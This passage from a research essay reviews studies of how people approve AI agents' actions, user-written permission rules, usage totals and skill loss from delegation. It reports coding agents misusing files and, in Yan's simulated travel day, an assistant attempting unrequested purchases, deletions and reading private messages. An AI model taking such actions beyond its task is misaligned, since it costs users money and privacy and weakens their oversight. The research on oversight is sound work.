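Developers who were careful with an agent's code weren't reliably more careful with its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues point out that the two tasks are quite different. A developer can review the code after the agent has finished, with all the changes together in a list called a diff. When an approval request comes partway through the work, she has to predict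 what the action will do.

She could get a similar overview from a log, but only 41 of the 203 developers (20%) said they logged or audited what their agents did. The rest may have kept ordinary session records without reading them. Few developers seem to look back over a week of approvals, so if they judged each one separately, they have little chance to correct the result later.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, were also more likely than others to approve actions without close review, for most kinds of action. More warnings about what agents can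 do might therefore change very little.

Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask about permissions developers had granted in advance. They note that it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, low-risk action without close review.

### What the incident reports add

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports about coding agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet led to either.

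The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge. Some reports involved both. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Reading such a request more slowly or considering it together with others wouldn't have helped.

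The 80 reports are 28% of the total, but we can't tell from them how risky automatic approval is. We would also need to know what share of trouble-free sessions ran without approvals. If that share was also 28%, the reports would be no evidence that automatic approval makes trouble more likely. People may also be more likely to post about an agent that wiped a drive unsupervised than about one whose mistake they approved themselves.

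According to Zhong and colleagues, users turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. A user who does this could be weighing all those interruptions against everything the agent might do, so the decision may not be a narrow one.

### Tired, hurried, trusting or narrow

Salerno and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. This rate alone is little evidence of how users decide, because if 93% of requests are useful and harmless, someone who reads every request in full could approve as many as someone who reads none.

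The interviews suggest several reasons for not reading. One practitioner called manual approval exhausting, and another complained of having to click every ten seconds. A third, with three hours left before a deadline, said "I'm not going to read anything", though this referred to the agent's finished work. Others relaxed as they came to trust the agent, and 32% of survey respondents said they pay less attention after it has performed reliably several times. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to assume that repeated approval shows what users want.

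Narrow bracketing could produce the same habit in someone who is neither tired nor hurried. Suppose one request in 1,000 would do damage that takes ten hours to repair, an average of 36 seconds per request. If reading a request carefully takes ten seconds and catches half of the dangerous ones, it saves an average of 18 seconds of repair and is worth doing. But a user who considers one request at a time may treat a risk of one in 1,000 as zero, so reading seems a waste of time to her. Over 1,000 requests, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 63%.

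Fatigue changes the calculation. Suppose she is so tired that she only skims each request, which takes two seconds and catches one in 20 dangerous requests. Skimming then saves 1.8 seconds on average, slightly less than the time it takes. She would lose nothing by turning the requests off, although she would do much better if she could read them properly.

These explanations predict different things about when people will read more closely:

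| Explanation | When people should read less | What should make them read more |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | After many requests in one session | A break, or fewer requests |
| Deadlines | When work is due soon | More time |
| Earned trust | After a run of good results | A mistake, or an unfamiliar agent |
| Narrow bracketing | At any time, if each risk seems small | Seeing the combined risk |

Researchers could test the first three with records that show how long people looked at each request, how many requests had come before it, when the work was due and whether the agent had recently made a mistake. Wu and colleagues propose testing whether people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. They also suggest that some developers have moved their attention elsewhere. More than half of those surveyed watch the agent's output and step in when needed, and usage records from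 Claude Code show that experienced users allow automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. Such developers may be supervising well while barely reading the requests.

Narrow bracketing needs a different test, because a tired user and one who brackets narrowly can give the same answers. Researchers could recruit people who are rested and in no hurry, explain what two permissions let an agent do together, and check that they have understood. They could then ask everyone whether to approve one of the permissions, telling half of them that the agent already holds the other. Broad bracketers should be more reluctant to approve if they are told this. If both groups gave the same answers, fatigue, deadlines and ignorance would be poor explanations, as would trust if the agent were new to everyone. None of the surveys recorded which permissions an agent already held when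 someone approved another, so they can't show how much of the careless approval comes from narrow bracketing.

The causes can also work together, since a user who judges each request separately may tire herself out on trivial ones.

### A simulated day with eighteen actions

If people approve too much when an agent asks during its work, they might do better to set rules beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who had no professional background in software. Each earned $10 for a session of about 11 minutes.

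Each participant supervised an imaginary AI assistant during a day of travel. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks. Unless the participant or a rule stopped it, the assistant phoned the airport, bought travel insurance for $12 and a lounge pass for $25, permanently deleted an old timesheet, announced the trip publicly, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

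One group allowed or denied all 18 actions. In another, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant. Yan had generated the model's decisions beforehand, and everyone in this group received the same ones. The ten referred actions included all seven overreach actions, which is the best case for automated review, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reviewer misses one.

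The remaining participants set four standing rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could act automatically, had to ask first, or could never act. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell under none of the rules and ran automatically.

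| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. Their adjusted blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person went unblocked. Their rate was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automated review, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

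The assistant still completed 94.1% of the required actions with per-action approval and 96.9% with automated review. Yan reports that completion stayed high with user-written rules. The strictest rules ("never") blocked 11 of the 385 required actions in that group.

Rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11. They also saved about 13 seconds in total, but that difference could have been due to chance. Participants seem to have spent around 31 seconds writing the rules and 98 seconds answering requests. They would write the rules only once, so they might save more time over a longer period.

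Yan assigned the first participants at random but later added people only to the group with rules, to bring its size closer to the others. This doesn't seem to have caused the result. Among the 94 participants assigned at random, the gap between rules and per-action approval was 25 points, although only 16 of them had written rules.

### Why the rules protected people less

Participants chose to be asked first in 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose this for all four of their rules. So 199 of the 245 overreach actions the group faced came back to them as individual requests, and they approved 133 of these (67%). Of the other 46 actions, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through.

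The other groups approved far fewer of the requests they received for the same seven actions, 40% with per-action approval and 46% with automated review. The pattern held for every action. For example, 35% of people with per-action approval let the assistant read private messages, compared with 74% of those whose rules required it to ask.

Part of that gap could arise because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so received no requests. But across all 245 actions, including those blocked or allowed by a rule, 60% still went ahead. That is well above the rates in the other two groups, so the lack of requests to the strictest people can't explain the whole gap.

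Fatigue doesn't explain it well either. People who wrote rules received fewer requests than those who approved every action, yet they approved a larger share of the overreach. The session was also too short for much trust to build, and nobody had a real deadline. Fatigue may still matter over weeks of work, which this experiment couldn't measure.

Yan could not establish why people with rules approved more, but the instructions may have contributed. People with automated review knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so a request signalled doubt. Those who had written rules knew that it would ask because they had told it to, so they may have treated the request as a formality. They may also have felt that the rules were already protecting them. Participants in all three groups reported high control over the assistant, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much overreach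 someone has allowed.

### Whether the rules widened the bracket

Someone who writes rules in advance might consider many future occasions together and consider how different permissions affect one another. The experiment gives little sign that people did either.

An "ask me first" rule decides nothing in advance, because the person still makes a narrow judgement later, about one action at a time. Only 26 rules, or 19%, did decide something in advance. These covered a whole class of actions, so they were broad at least in that sense, but Yan didn't record how people arrived at them.

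Many participants had a good reason to postpone the decision. Before writing the rules, everyone had answered questions about two examples from each category. The category "delete something", for instance, included an obvious piece of junk and an old record. In 53 of the 66 cases where someone answered the two examples differently, they chose to be asked. A single rule would have been too strict for one example or too loose for the other. More specific rules, such as one for messages to people the user already writes to, might have let participants decide more in advance.

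Apart from the problem with the categories, participants had to write their rules without knowing what the agent would attempt. Every attempt to access private information in the simulated day was overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked no legitimate action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose to be asked.

Postponing the decision also let people abandon their own standards. In 56 cases, participants received a request for a kind of action they had said in the opening questions the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of these requests. Some may have reconsidered once they saw the details, such as a lounge pass costing only $25. Others may have made an exception they would have ruled out in advance. Like a daily goal, a standing rule can prevent such exceptions only if the person commits to it beforehand.

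The participants had no way to act on any thoughts about how permissions affect one another, because each rule covered one category and none could depend on another. For example, a person could not allow the assistant to send messages only if it had no access to private information. She could ban one of the two outright, but nothing in the setup showed her what they would make possible together.

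The choices may still show some broader thinking. Someone who has banned access to private information has less reason to worry about what the assistant sends, so she might relax her rule on sending. A narrow bracketer, who considers each rule separately, would not have that reason to relax it. Researchers could look for this pattern in Yan's released records, but they would be unlikely to detect it with only 26 decisive rules among 35 people. A stronger test would randomly fix one rule for each participant, explain how it affects the risk of the others, and see whether participants changed the rules they could still write.

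## Showing people a running total of their use

An approval request shows a user one action, and few developers look back over what they have approved. A running total of everything a user has used or handed over so far, like the minutes on a phone's screen-time page, might help. The closest evidence on whether it would change the user's next decision to hand over a task comes from charges for AI use and trials of screen-time apps.

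### A new charge for images

In March 2023, the image generator Midjourney stopped offering free trials. *How Costs Influence Preferences for Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (Wang and Lee, 2026) examines how having to pay affected people's requests, using more than 1.8 million prompts given to Midjourney and a rival, BlueWillow.

People can search for a good picture with an AI system in two ways. Someone who wants a lighthouse for a book cover can ask for "a lighthouse" repeatedly until chance produces one she likes, which leaves most of the search to the system. Or she can guide the search by specifying the weather, the angle and the colours, and refining her instructions after each attempt.

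Wang and Lee compared the change on Midjourney with the change on BlueWillow over the same period. For example, using invented numbers, if guided searching had risen by 12 percentage points on Midjourney and 5 on BlueWillow, they would have attributed the extra 7 points to the charge. This removes the effect of trends common to both services, such as people getting better at writing prompts. But a charge also drives away people who won't pay, so the comparison is most informative when it follows the same users before and after the charge.

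After the charge, people guided the system more. They wrote more precise prompts, asked for less varied pictures, and relied on chance mostly late in a search, once they had narrowed down what they wanted. Some ways of guiding the system cost more than leaving it to chance, so Wang and Lee conclude that people wanted control as well as savings. The pictures suggest that the new approach also helped people reach results they were satisfied with.

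Wang and Lee studied how Midjourney's users responded to a new charge. They didn't compare people who saw a running total of their use with people who didn't. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes their result as what happens "when users can see what their use costs", which makes the research sound like a study of displays. The cost in the study was a price in money, and nobody showed users how much skill they were losing or how much control they had given up.

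Charging for attempts can change behaviour without making anyone bracket more broadly. If each attempt costs money, even a person who thinks only about the next picture has a reason to write a better prompt. If a service sells a fixed monthly allowance instead, a wasted attempt leaves one fewer for later, which a broad bracketer would take into account. The shift that Wang and Lee found could come from narrow or broad bracketers.

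### What people do about a large bill

Some people add up what they spend on AI without any help. One man interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) spent over $10 a day and was alarmed by the monthly total, which would be about $300. He had bracketed broadly, and he responded by sending his trivial questions to a cheaper, faster model, but there is no sign that he handed less over to AI.

Users of OpenClaw, an AI agent for everyday tasks, describe something similar in online posts. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) classified 10,549 posts about keeping the agent affordable, and 64% were mainly about the resources it consumed. People writing about affordability will naturally mention bills, so this figure doesn't show how many users had a problem. Users got the bill after the work was done and couldn't tell from it which of the agent's actions had cost money. They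 tended to move their spending instead of stopping it, for example by finding a better-value subscription or an agent that used less computing per request.

These are reasonable responses to a total in dollars. But a principal who is losing the ability to write her own reports would lose it just as quickly with a cheaper model, and a display of her spending might reassure her when she switched.

### Screen time that everyone could see

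Phones record how long people use them, and researchers have tested several ways of using that record. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song asked about 2,000 American adults to install an app that recorded their screen time (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. All participants could open the app to see their totals for the day and the week, and those in the control group had it open for about a minute a day.

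A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app closed when time ran out. Some people could get more time immediately, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend the limit at all. Over 12 weeks, access to limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. In the working paper, the effect declines slightly over time, but *Digital addiction* (2026), a later brief by the same researchers, calls it stable.

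Everyone in the experiment could see their running totals, so the 22 minutes are the effect of adding limits to the display. We can't tell from the experiment what the display did by itself. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched how much they thought they should use each app, and Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

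Ignorance of the total doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Before asking people to predict their use over the next three weeks, Allcott and colleagues told them their average for the previous three. People in the control group still guessed too low, but only by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. The researchers estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 48 minutes of use a day. That estimate depends on assumptions in their model, but it is eight times the error that better information could have corrected.

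A running total also matters less to people who are happy with how much they use. In the same experiment, about 42% of participants didn't want to change their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth, according to the 2026 brief.

Payment had the largest effect. Another randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they used the six kinds of app 56 minutes less per day, a fall of 39%. Their use was still 19 minutes per day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This persistence is evidence of habit, since using the phone less for a while made it easier to keep using it less.

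The participants correctly predicted that some of the reduction would last after the payments ended. They also learned about the payments three weeks in advance, so they could have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. But they cut down early by only 12% as much as the model predicts for people who act on what they know about habit, and possibly not at all. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people can be aware of a habit and still choose as if they weren't paying attention to it. A student may likewise let a chatbot write today's opening paragraph despite knowing that this will make tomorrow's harder to write.

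### Feedback without a limit

In *Your Screen Time App Is Keeping Track*, Zimmermann reports a field study of 242 people in which tracking made them more aware of their screen time but was less likely to make them reduce it.

*Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction* (Zimmermann and Sobolev, 2023) compared people who only monitored their use with people who also committed to time limits or turned their screens grey. Among the 112 participants, greyscale cut screen time immediately compared with monitoring alone, while time limits led to a smaller and more gradual fall. Neither strategy had an immediate effect on well-being or academic performance.

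Greyscale makes the phone a little duller each time people look at it, without showing them their total, so it can work on someone who thinks only about the next few minutes. Payment can too, because it puts a price on each hour. These trials therefore support changing what each use costs or how pleasant it is, and letting people restrict themselves in advance. They give much less support to the idea that seeing a total leads people to consider their choices together.

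It may also help if people choose the restriction themselves. In a 35-day experiment with 149 volunteers by Sachdeva and colleagues (2026), reported by ScienceAlert, phone use fell further on average among people who chose their own goal for cutting down. Someone who has just seen her total may be better able to choose such a goal, so a display might help most when she decides about her future use immediately afterwards. With AI, she would need a rule that stops the handover. Most of the rules in the simulated travel day only made the assistant ask again, whereas the phone limits closed the app.

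AI totals might have more effect than screen-time totals for two reasons. First, many phone users already know roughly that they spend hours on social media, but *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people underestimate the rate of AI use and overestimate its benefits on simple tasks. If they underestimate their own use, a count would tell them something new. Second, a person who finds an AI tool useful but not tempting could act on the total without having to resist a craving.

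### A good total and a bad next choice

A running total describes the past, and the past can look fine when the next handover is a mistake. The invented principal whose n handovers are worth 10n − n² points should stop at five. If she could see the value of the whole arrangement after each one, she would see this:

| Tasks handed over | Running total | Added by the latest task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 1 |
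| 6 | 24 | −1 |
| 8 | 16 | −5 |
| 10 | 0 | −9 |
| 11 | −11 | −11 |

The total stays positive until the tenth task, so a principal who checks only whether the arrangement is worth having will hand over too many tasks. She needs the right-hand column, which shows how the latest task changed the total. Even with that column, she won't learn that handing over the sixth task was a mistake until she has done it.

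When the loss on one task doesn't affect the loss on another, the running total has a different use. A principal who ignores a loss of 1.2 points on each task would notice a loss of 12 after ten tasks and realise that she had been ignoring something. Her reason to refuse the eleventh task is the further 1.2 points it will lose her, not the 12 that are already gone.

A projection would be more useful for both problems because it covers choices the user can still make. Before handing over her next letter, a trainee solicitor might see "At this rate you will draft 12 of your next 200 letters yourself". This widens the bracket, whereas "This draft will cost 4p" shows only the cost of one choice. To test which works best, researchers could charge everyone the same amount and vary whether they see the price of the next request, the amount spent so far, or the amount they will have spent by the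 end of the year.

### What a total should count

Dollars and minutes are easy to count, but a principal who worries about depending on AI cares about her judgement, her skill and the system's powers. The obvious way to count each of these could mislead her.

To track her judgement, a display could show the share of the AI system's decisions that she accepts unchanged. This share alone doesn't show how carefully she reads, and neither does the 93% approval rate among Claude Code users. It rises when the system improves, even if she checks just as carefully, and it falls if she changes a comma in every second AI-drafted reply without reading the figures. A better measure would be how many known errors she catches before anything goes out, if a designer inserted a few with her agreement. Her own confidence is a poor substitute, since Yao cites experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people adopted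 AI suggestions with little scrutiny and reported higher confidence even after the AI had made mistakes.

People use AI for different parts of a task, so the obvious count for skill, the number of tasks a person no longer does unaided, doesn't show how much of the work she still does. In the experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, some participants pasted the whole task into the AI system, while one wrote her own one-sentence summary of a story and then asked for comments on it. A simple count would record one AI-assisted task for each of them, though the participant who wrote her own summary had done most of the work.

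Yao found signs that the same pattern of AI use can be associated with either less skill or more. He followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. He couldn't observe their AI use, so he used likely traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among people with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, those with stronger traces improved less. People whose traces were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall equal to roughly 6% of the average gain.

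But among people who had started in the AI era and reached one of the elite contests, a larger shift towards this pattern was associated with higher team scores. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), and both findings are correlations. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds keep out people who let AI replace their practice and admit people who use it to practise better. If he is right, a message such as "You used AI on 80% of your problems" could be good or bad news, depending on how the programmer used it.

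Counting successes could mislead her even more. Yao describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised high-school students' practice grades in mathematics by 48% but lowered their grades in exams without AI by 17%. A running total of practice grades would not have shown that loss. An AI tutor that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. A principal who wants to know whether she is keeping a skill would have to do some of the work without AI, perhaps one report in ten, and compare the results over time.

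A display that counts the permissions in force could mislead users, because the count can fall while the system gains power. If a developer replaces ten rules, each allowing one command, with a single rule allowing any command, her count drops from ten to one. Two permissions could also be more dangerous than twelve if the two let the system read private mail and send messages. A display could instead show what the permissions allow together and when she last needed each one, so that she could start by removing those she no longer uses.

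## Whether one user's many small handovers add up to an unwanted total

A display can reveal an unwanted total only if there is one. The fear that ordinary AI users are building one up comes from cases like this. An office worker asks her AI assistant where to eat, which of two suppliers to hire and how to word an email, and gets good advice each time. Over a few months she decides about two hundred times that a question isn't worth answering by herself. Each decision is sensible, but through all of them she hands much of her judgement to the assistant, which she never agreed to do as a single choice.

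According to this argument, each success makes the assistant seem more reliable and the user's own judgement seem less worth using. She then asks more often, gets less practice, and has more reason to ask next time. Good advice sustains this cycle, because repeated mistakes would annoy her enough that she would start thinking for herself.

One writer, arguing from personal experience, is about 80% confident that successful delegation leads to more delegation, but only about 40% confident that this adds up to a lasting loss of control over one's own life. Both numbers are rough guesses, but the gap is reasonable, because someone could ask an AI for more restaurant tips every month without losing anything she values.

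The same writer mostly accepts the objection that people have long relied on maps, calculators, doctors and friends who know about wine, and that few of them miss the lost practice. Someone who stops agonising over dinner may also have more energy for choices she cares about. The writer replies first that a general assistant can answer almost any question about what to do, while a calculator only does arithmetic, so there is no obvious limit to what the user might hand over. The second reply is that a user may never find out that she took slightly bad advice about suppliers, whereas someone who misreads a map ends up in the wrong town and learns from it.

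### Whether every step can be right and the total wrong

Suppose a user decides two hundred times to hand a task to AI, and each decision leaves her better off, counting all its effects on her. Together they can't leave her worse off than when she started, because the total is the sum of those gains. If she does end up worse off, at least one of the decisions made her worse off, even if it seemed sensible.

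She may have overlooked how each handover affected the others, like the principal who accepted all twenty tasks. Or she may have treated a small loss as zero. Suppose she loses three minutes of practice with each decision she hands over. Over two hundred decisions, she loses ten hours. That hardly matters if she would have spent them choosing restaurants, but it might matter if she is a purchasing manager who would have spent them comparing suppliers' quotes.

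Whether the total is unwanted may also depend on when we ask the user, because what she wants can change along the way. A new manager who hopes to become a good writer might have AI write her emails and, a year later, no longer care about writing. Each handover suited her at the time, but she would have refused the result at the start.

A user may want the total of her handovers even if she never agreed to it. Few people made a single decision to stop memorising phone numbers, but most would probably agree to it now.

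### A model of reliance that feeds itself

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turn a similar loop into mathematics. A learner faces many similar tasks, does some of them herself and hands over the rest. Her skill runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work. It rises when she practises and falls when she hands tasks over. The share of tasks she hands over changes too:

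rate of change of p = κ p(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²].

Here p is the share she hands over, θ is her skill, a is the AI system's skill, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The squared terms measure how far her work and the system's fall short of perfect. She hands over more when the system does better than she does, and less when it does worse. The factor p(1 − p) slows the change when she hands over almost nothing or almost everything.

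The equation includes how well she performs now but leaves out how today's handovers will affect her skill later. In that respect she resembles a narrow bracketer, although someone who didn't know her skill was fading would behave the same way.

In this model, the skill a learner loses by handing over more tasks needn't depend on how many she already hands over. Suppose she always hands over the same share. If forgetting is as strong as learning, her skill settles at the share of tasks she still does herself. Each 10% she hands over then lowers it by a tenth of full skill, so the losses simply add up. If forgetting is half as strong, the first 10% lowers her skill by about 5 points out of 100 and the last 10% by about 18. If forgetting is twice as strong, the first 10% lowers it the most, and someone who had already handed over nine tasks in ten would lose little by handing over the tenth.

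The outcome becomes less predictable when the learner adjusts the share according to results. Either she keeps practising until she does everything herself at full skill, or she hands over everything and loses the skill completely. Where she starts determines which of these happens. In the paper's standard settings, the AI system has a skill of 0.5 and forgetting is twice as strong as learning. An approximate formula in the paper then gives these tipping points:

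| Learner's skill at the start | Becomes fully reliant if she starts by handing over more than |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% of tasks |
| 0.5 | 33% of tasks |
| 0.6 | 43% of tasks |

Two learners with a skill of 0.4 can therefore reach opposite outcomes if one begins by handing over 20% of her tasks and the other 30%. Beginners are more fragile than experts because their skill compares less favourably with the system's.

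A better AI system lowers every tipping point, which fits the claim that good advice drives the loop. For a learner with a skill of 0.8, the tipping point falls from about 60% of tasks handed over at the start to 11% when the system's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

Unnoticed mistakes make things worse because they lead the learner to overrate the system. If a learner with a skill of 0.6 thinks the system's skill is also 0.6 when it is really 0.5, she becomes reliant at 25% instead of 43%, even though she does better work than the system. This supports the reply that a map is safer to rely on because its user notices when she has gone wrong.

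### How much the reliant learner loses

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a learner who starts out less skilled than the AI system will eventually do worse with it than without it. The system may help her at first, and a better system can help for longer. But a learner who does everything herself keeps improving and at some point overtakes the system.

This result depends on the model's assumption that anyone becomes perfect with enough practice, while the AI system always falls short. That may be plausible for a student learning to write essays, but it is much less plausible for a bank clerk looking for fraud in a million transactions, who will never overtake a good program however long she practises.

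The loss also depends on the system's skill. A fully reliant learner produces work as good as the system's. On the model's scale, where perfect work scores 0, her shortfall is 0.25 if the system's skill is 0.5 and 0.01 if it is 0.9. Better AI therefore makes lasting reliance more likely but reduces the loss from it, as long as the system remains available. If the provider withdraws it, the reliant learner has no skill of her own, however good the system was.

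A learner can also keep some skill by studying what the AI produces. When Huang and Vishnoi allow for this, a reliant learner no longer ends up with zero skill, though she still hands over every task. An apprentice who reads each AI-written contract closely is better placed to keep some skill than one who forwards it unread.

One possible remedy is to add a fixed penalty to each handover, representing the skill the user will lose later. If the penalty is just large enough to make a system with a skill of 0.5 seem like one with 0.4, a learner with a skill of 0.4 could begin by handing over up to 43% of her tasks, compared with 24% without the penalty. She wouldn't need to see a total, because each decision would already account for part of its future effect.

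Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show what patterns are possible, and they have not fitted it to real people. They assume that handing over a task erodes skill and that people rely more on whatever has been performing better. In the model, these two assumptions are enough to trap someone in reliance. We would need evidence to know whether the assumptions describe an office worker choosing suppliers.

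### What happens to skill in practice

Some professionals seem to get worse at working without AI. Yao cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance was introduced, the rate at which they found adenomas without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other things may have changed over the same period, but a fall of that size would matter to patients.

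Other workers keep what they learn while using AI. At a call centre studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, staff who had been using an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than before they got it. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers, junior lawyers who had used AI later did no better without it, on average, than a control group. But their scores were more often good or poor, which suggests that AI had helped some of them learn and had replaced learning for others.

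Yao's own study followed programmers for much longer. Its signs of AI-style practice included more first-attempt successes, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick corrections (new attempts within 30 minutes of a wrong answer). Someone who pastes in AI-written code will often succeed at once, but when the code fails, she may not be able to fix it quickly because she didn't write it.

Outside the elite contests, among people who had entered rated contests by 2018, the link between AI-style practice and slower improvement was weak and could have been due to chance. The link was about twice as strong among people who entered after June 2021, when the first widely used AI coding tool appeared, as among those who entered between 2019 and June 2021. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing practice.

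AI-era contestants showed the opposite result in the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which bans AI and has teams of three compete in person under supervision. A one-standard-deviation larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8 for these contestants' teams. The sample was only 67 people, and because each score belongs to a team, teammates may account for some of the difference.

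### What the programmers' results can't show

The habits may not be a sign of AI use. When Yao compared people at the same stage of their careers, those who had started before AI coding tools existed had the same habits as those who started afterwards. The change from the oldest group to the newest was also largest on fairly hard problems, not on the easy ones where AI was most likely to give a correct first answer. A gradual change in how programmers practise could explain both findings.

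Even if the habits come from AI, they may not have caused the slower improvement. Programmers who were losing interest might both rely on AI and improve less. Yao compared people with similar earlier ratings, which removes some differences in ability but not differences in motivation. He calculates that a fairly small unmeasured difference could explain why AI-style practice predicted slower improvement outside the elite contests but not among people linked to them.

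Only people who had qualified reached the finals, so we can't tell from the good results there whether the same style of practice would help everyone else. Yao also can't say whether the contests select people who already use AI well or whether knowing that a test without AI is coming encourages people to use it well.

A programmer's rating measures her position relative to others, so if everyone lost the same amount of skill, the ratings wouldn't move. Yao also fitted a straight line, which assigns the same loss to each step towards AI-style practice, so the fit can't show whether the fiftieth handover reduces skill more than the first. The study therefore offers some evidence that skill can suffer, but none on whether the losses from separate handovers make one another worse.

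### What people want to hand over

A person could lose skill by handing tasks to AI and be content with the exchange. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults what they would want an AI agent to do for them. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, including travel, health, money and creative work. Each person judged nine tasks, one chosen at random from each area.

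For each task, respondents said how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do the task completely:

| Answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

Respondents were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and most reluctant to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 32% of responses were "none". On average, they would have handed over a lot or all of the work on between three and four of their nine tasks.

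The questionnaire had no question about the nine tasks together. The closest question was how worried the person would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI system could fully perform the task. People who worried more wanted to hand over less, but they answered separately for each task, such as finding a restaurant or writing in a journal. Someone could be slightly worried about each of the nine tasks and very worried about losing all of them, and their answers wouldn't show the greater worry.

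Adding up how much each person wanted to hand over would give the researchers only the size of each total. To learn whether a total was unwanted, they would have to show it to that person and ask.

Wheeler and colleagues cite a broader question from a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, in which most American adults said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. They may have been thinking of banks, employers and websites that use AI on them, rather than objecting to how much they had chosen to hand over to AI themselves.

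Some of the survey's findings fit the idea that delegation reinforces itself. People who had already used AI for a task wanted to hand over more of it, even after Wheeler and colleagues allowed for trust, expected savings and other differences. But people who liked the idea of handing over a task would also have been more likely to try it. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so the results can't show whether using AI changed what people wanted.

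Respondents also described how they would like the AI system to work. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want it to do much of a task while they keep the final say. One respondent, for instance, wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask for approval before booking. Yet only 8.8% of the descriptions included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the system did. Help or collaboration came up in 66% and independent action in 48%, and many descriptions mentioned both. People may have taken their final say for granted, or not thought about it until an example brought it to mind.

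The sample probably understates objections. About 62% of respondents had a positive attitude to AI, and more than half used chatbots such as ChatGPT at least daily. They were also imagining tasks that went well. Wheeler and colleagues suggest following people over time to see whether they keep the same limits after an agent has succeeded or failed. Such a study could also detect cases like the manager who stops caring about her writing, if researchers recorded what people wanted before they began handing tasks to AI.

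People's decisions about single tasks may already protect them from some unwanted totals. A person who refuses to use AI for her journal will keep that part of her life whatever else she hands over.

### A total can be unwanted, welcome or somebody else's problem

It would be a mistake to treat every large total as a failure. Suppose three people look back over a year of handovers:

| What the year adds up to | The person's own view | What seeing the total can do |
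|---|---|---|
| AI wrote 180 of a trainee solicitor's 200 letters | She wanted to learn to write them and rejects the total | Give her a reason to take some letters back |
| AI planned 200 of a father's family dinners | He is glad of the free time and accepts the total | Reassure him, or lead him to hand over more |
| AI did all the work that a firm's juniors used to learn from | The owner likes the savings, and the harm falls mainly on others | Show her the savings, unless it also counts the lost training |

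Only the solicitor's case matches the worry that people drift into something they would refuse. Broad bracketing, or considering the handovers together, could help her if she sees the total while there is still time to practise. The father is like people who accept more good bets once they see the combined odds, so he may have been handing over too little.

The firm's owner might change her mind if the display included the juniors. She knows them, and she alone decides whether they get to practise. A year's total could show her something she would never notice from one spreadsheet. Whether she acts on it depends on how much she cares about them and whether she will need experienced staff later.

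Broad bracketing can do much less when thousands of people cause the harm together.

### When everyone else is handing over too

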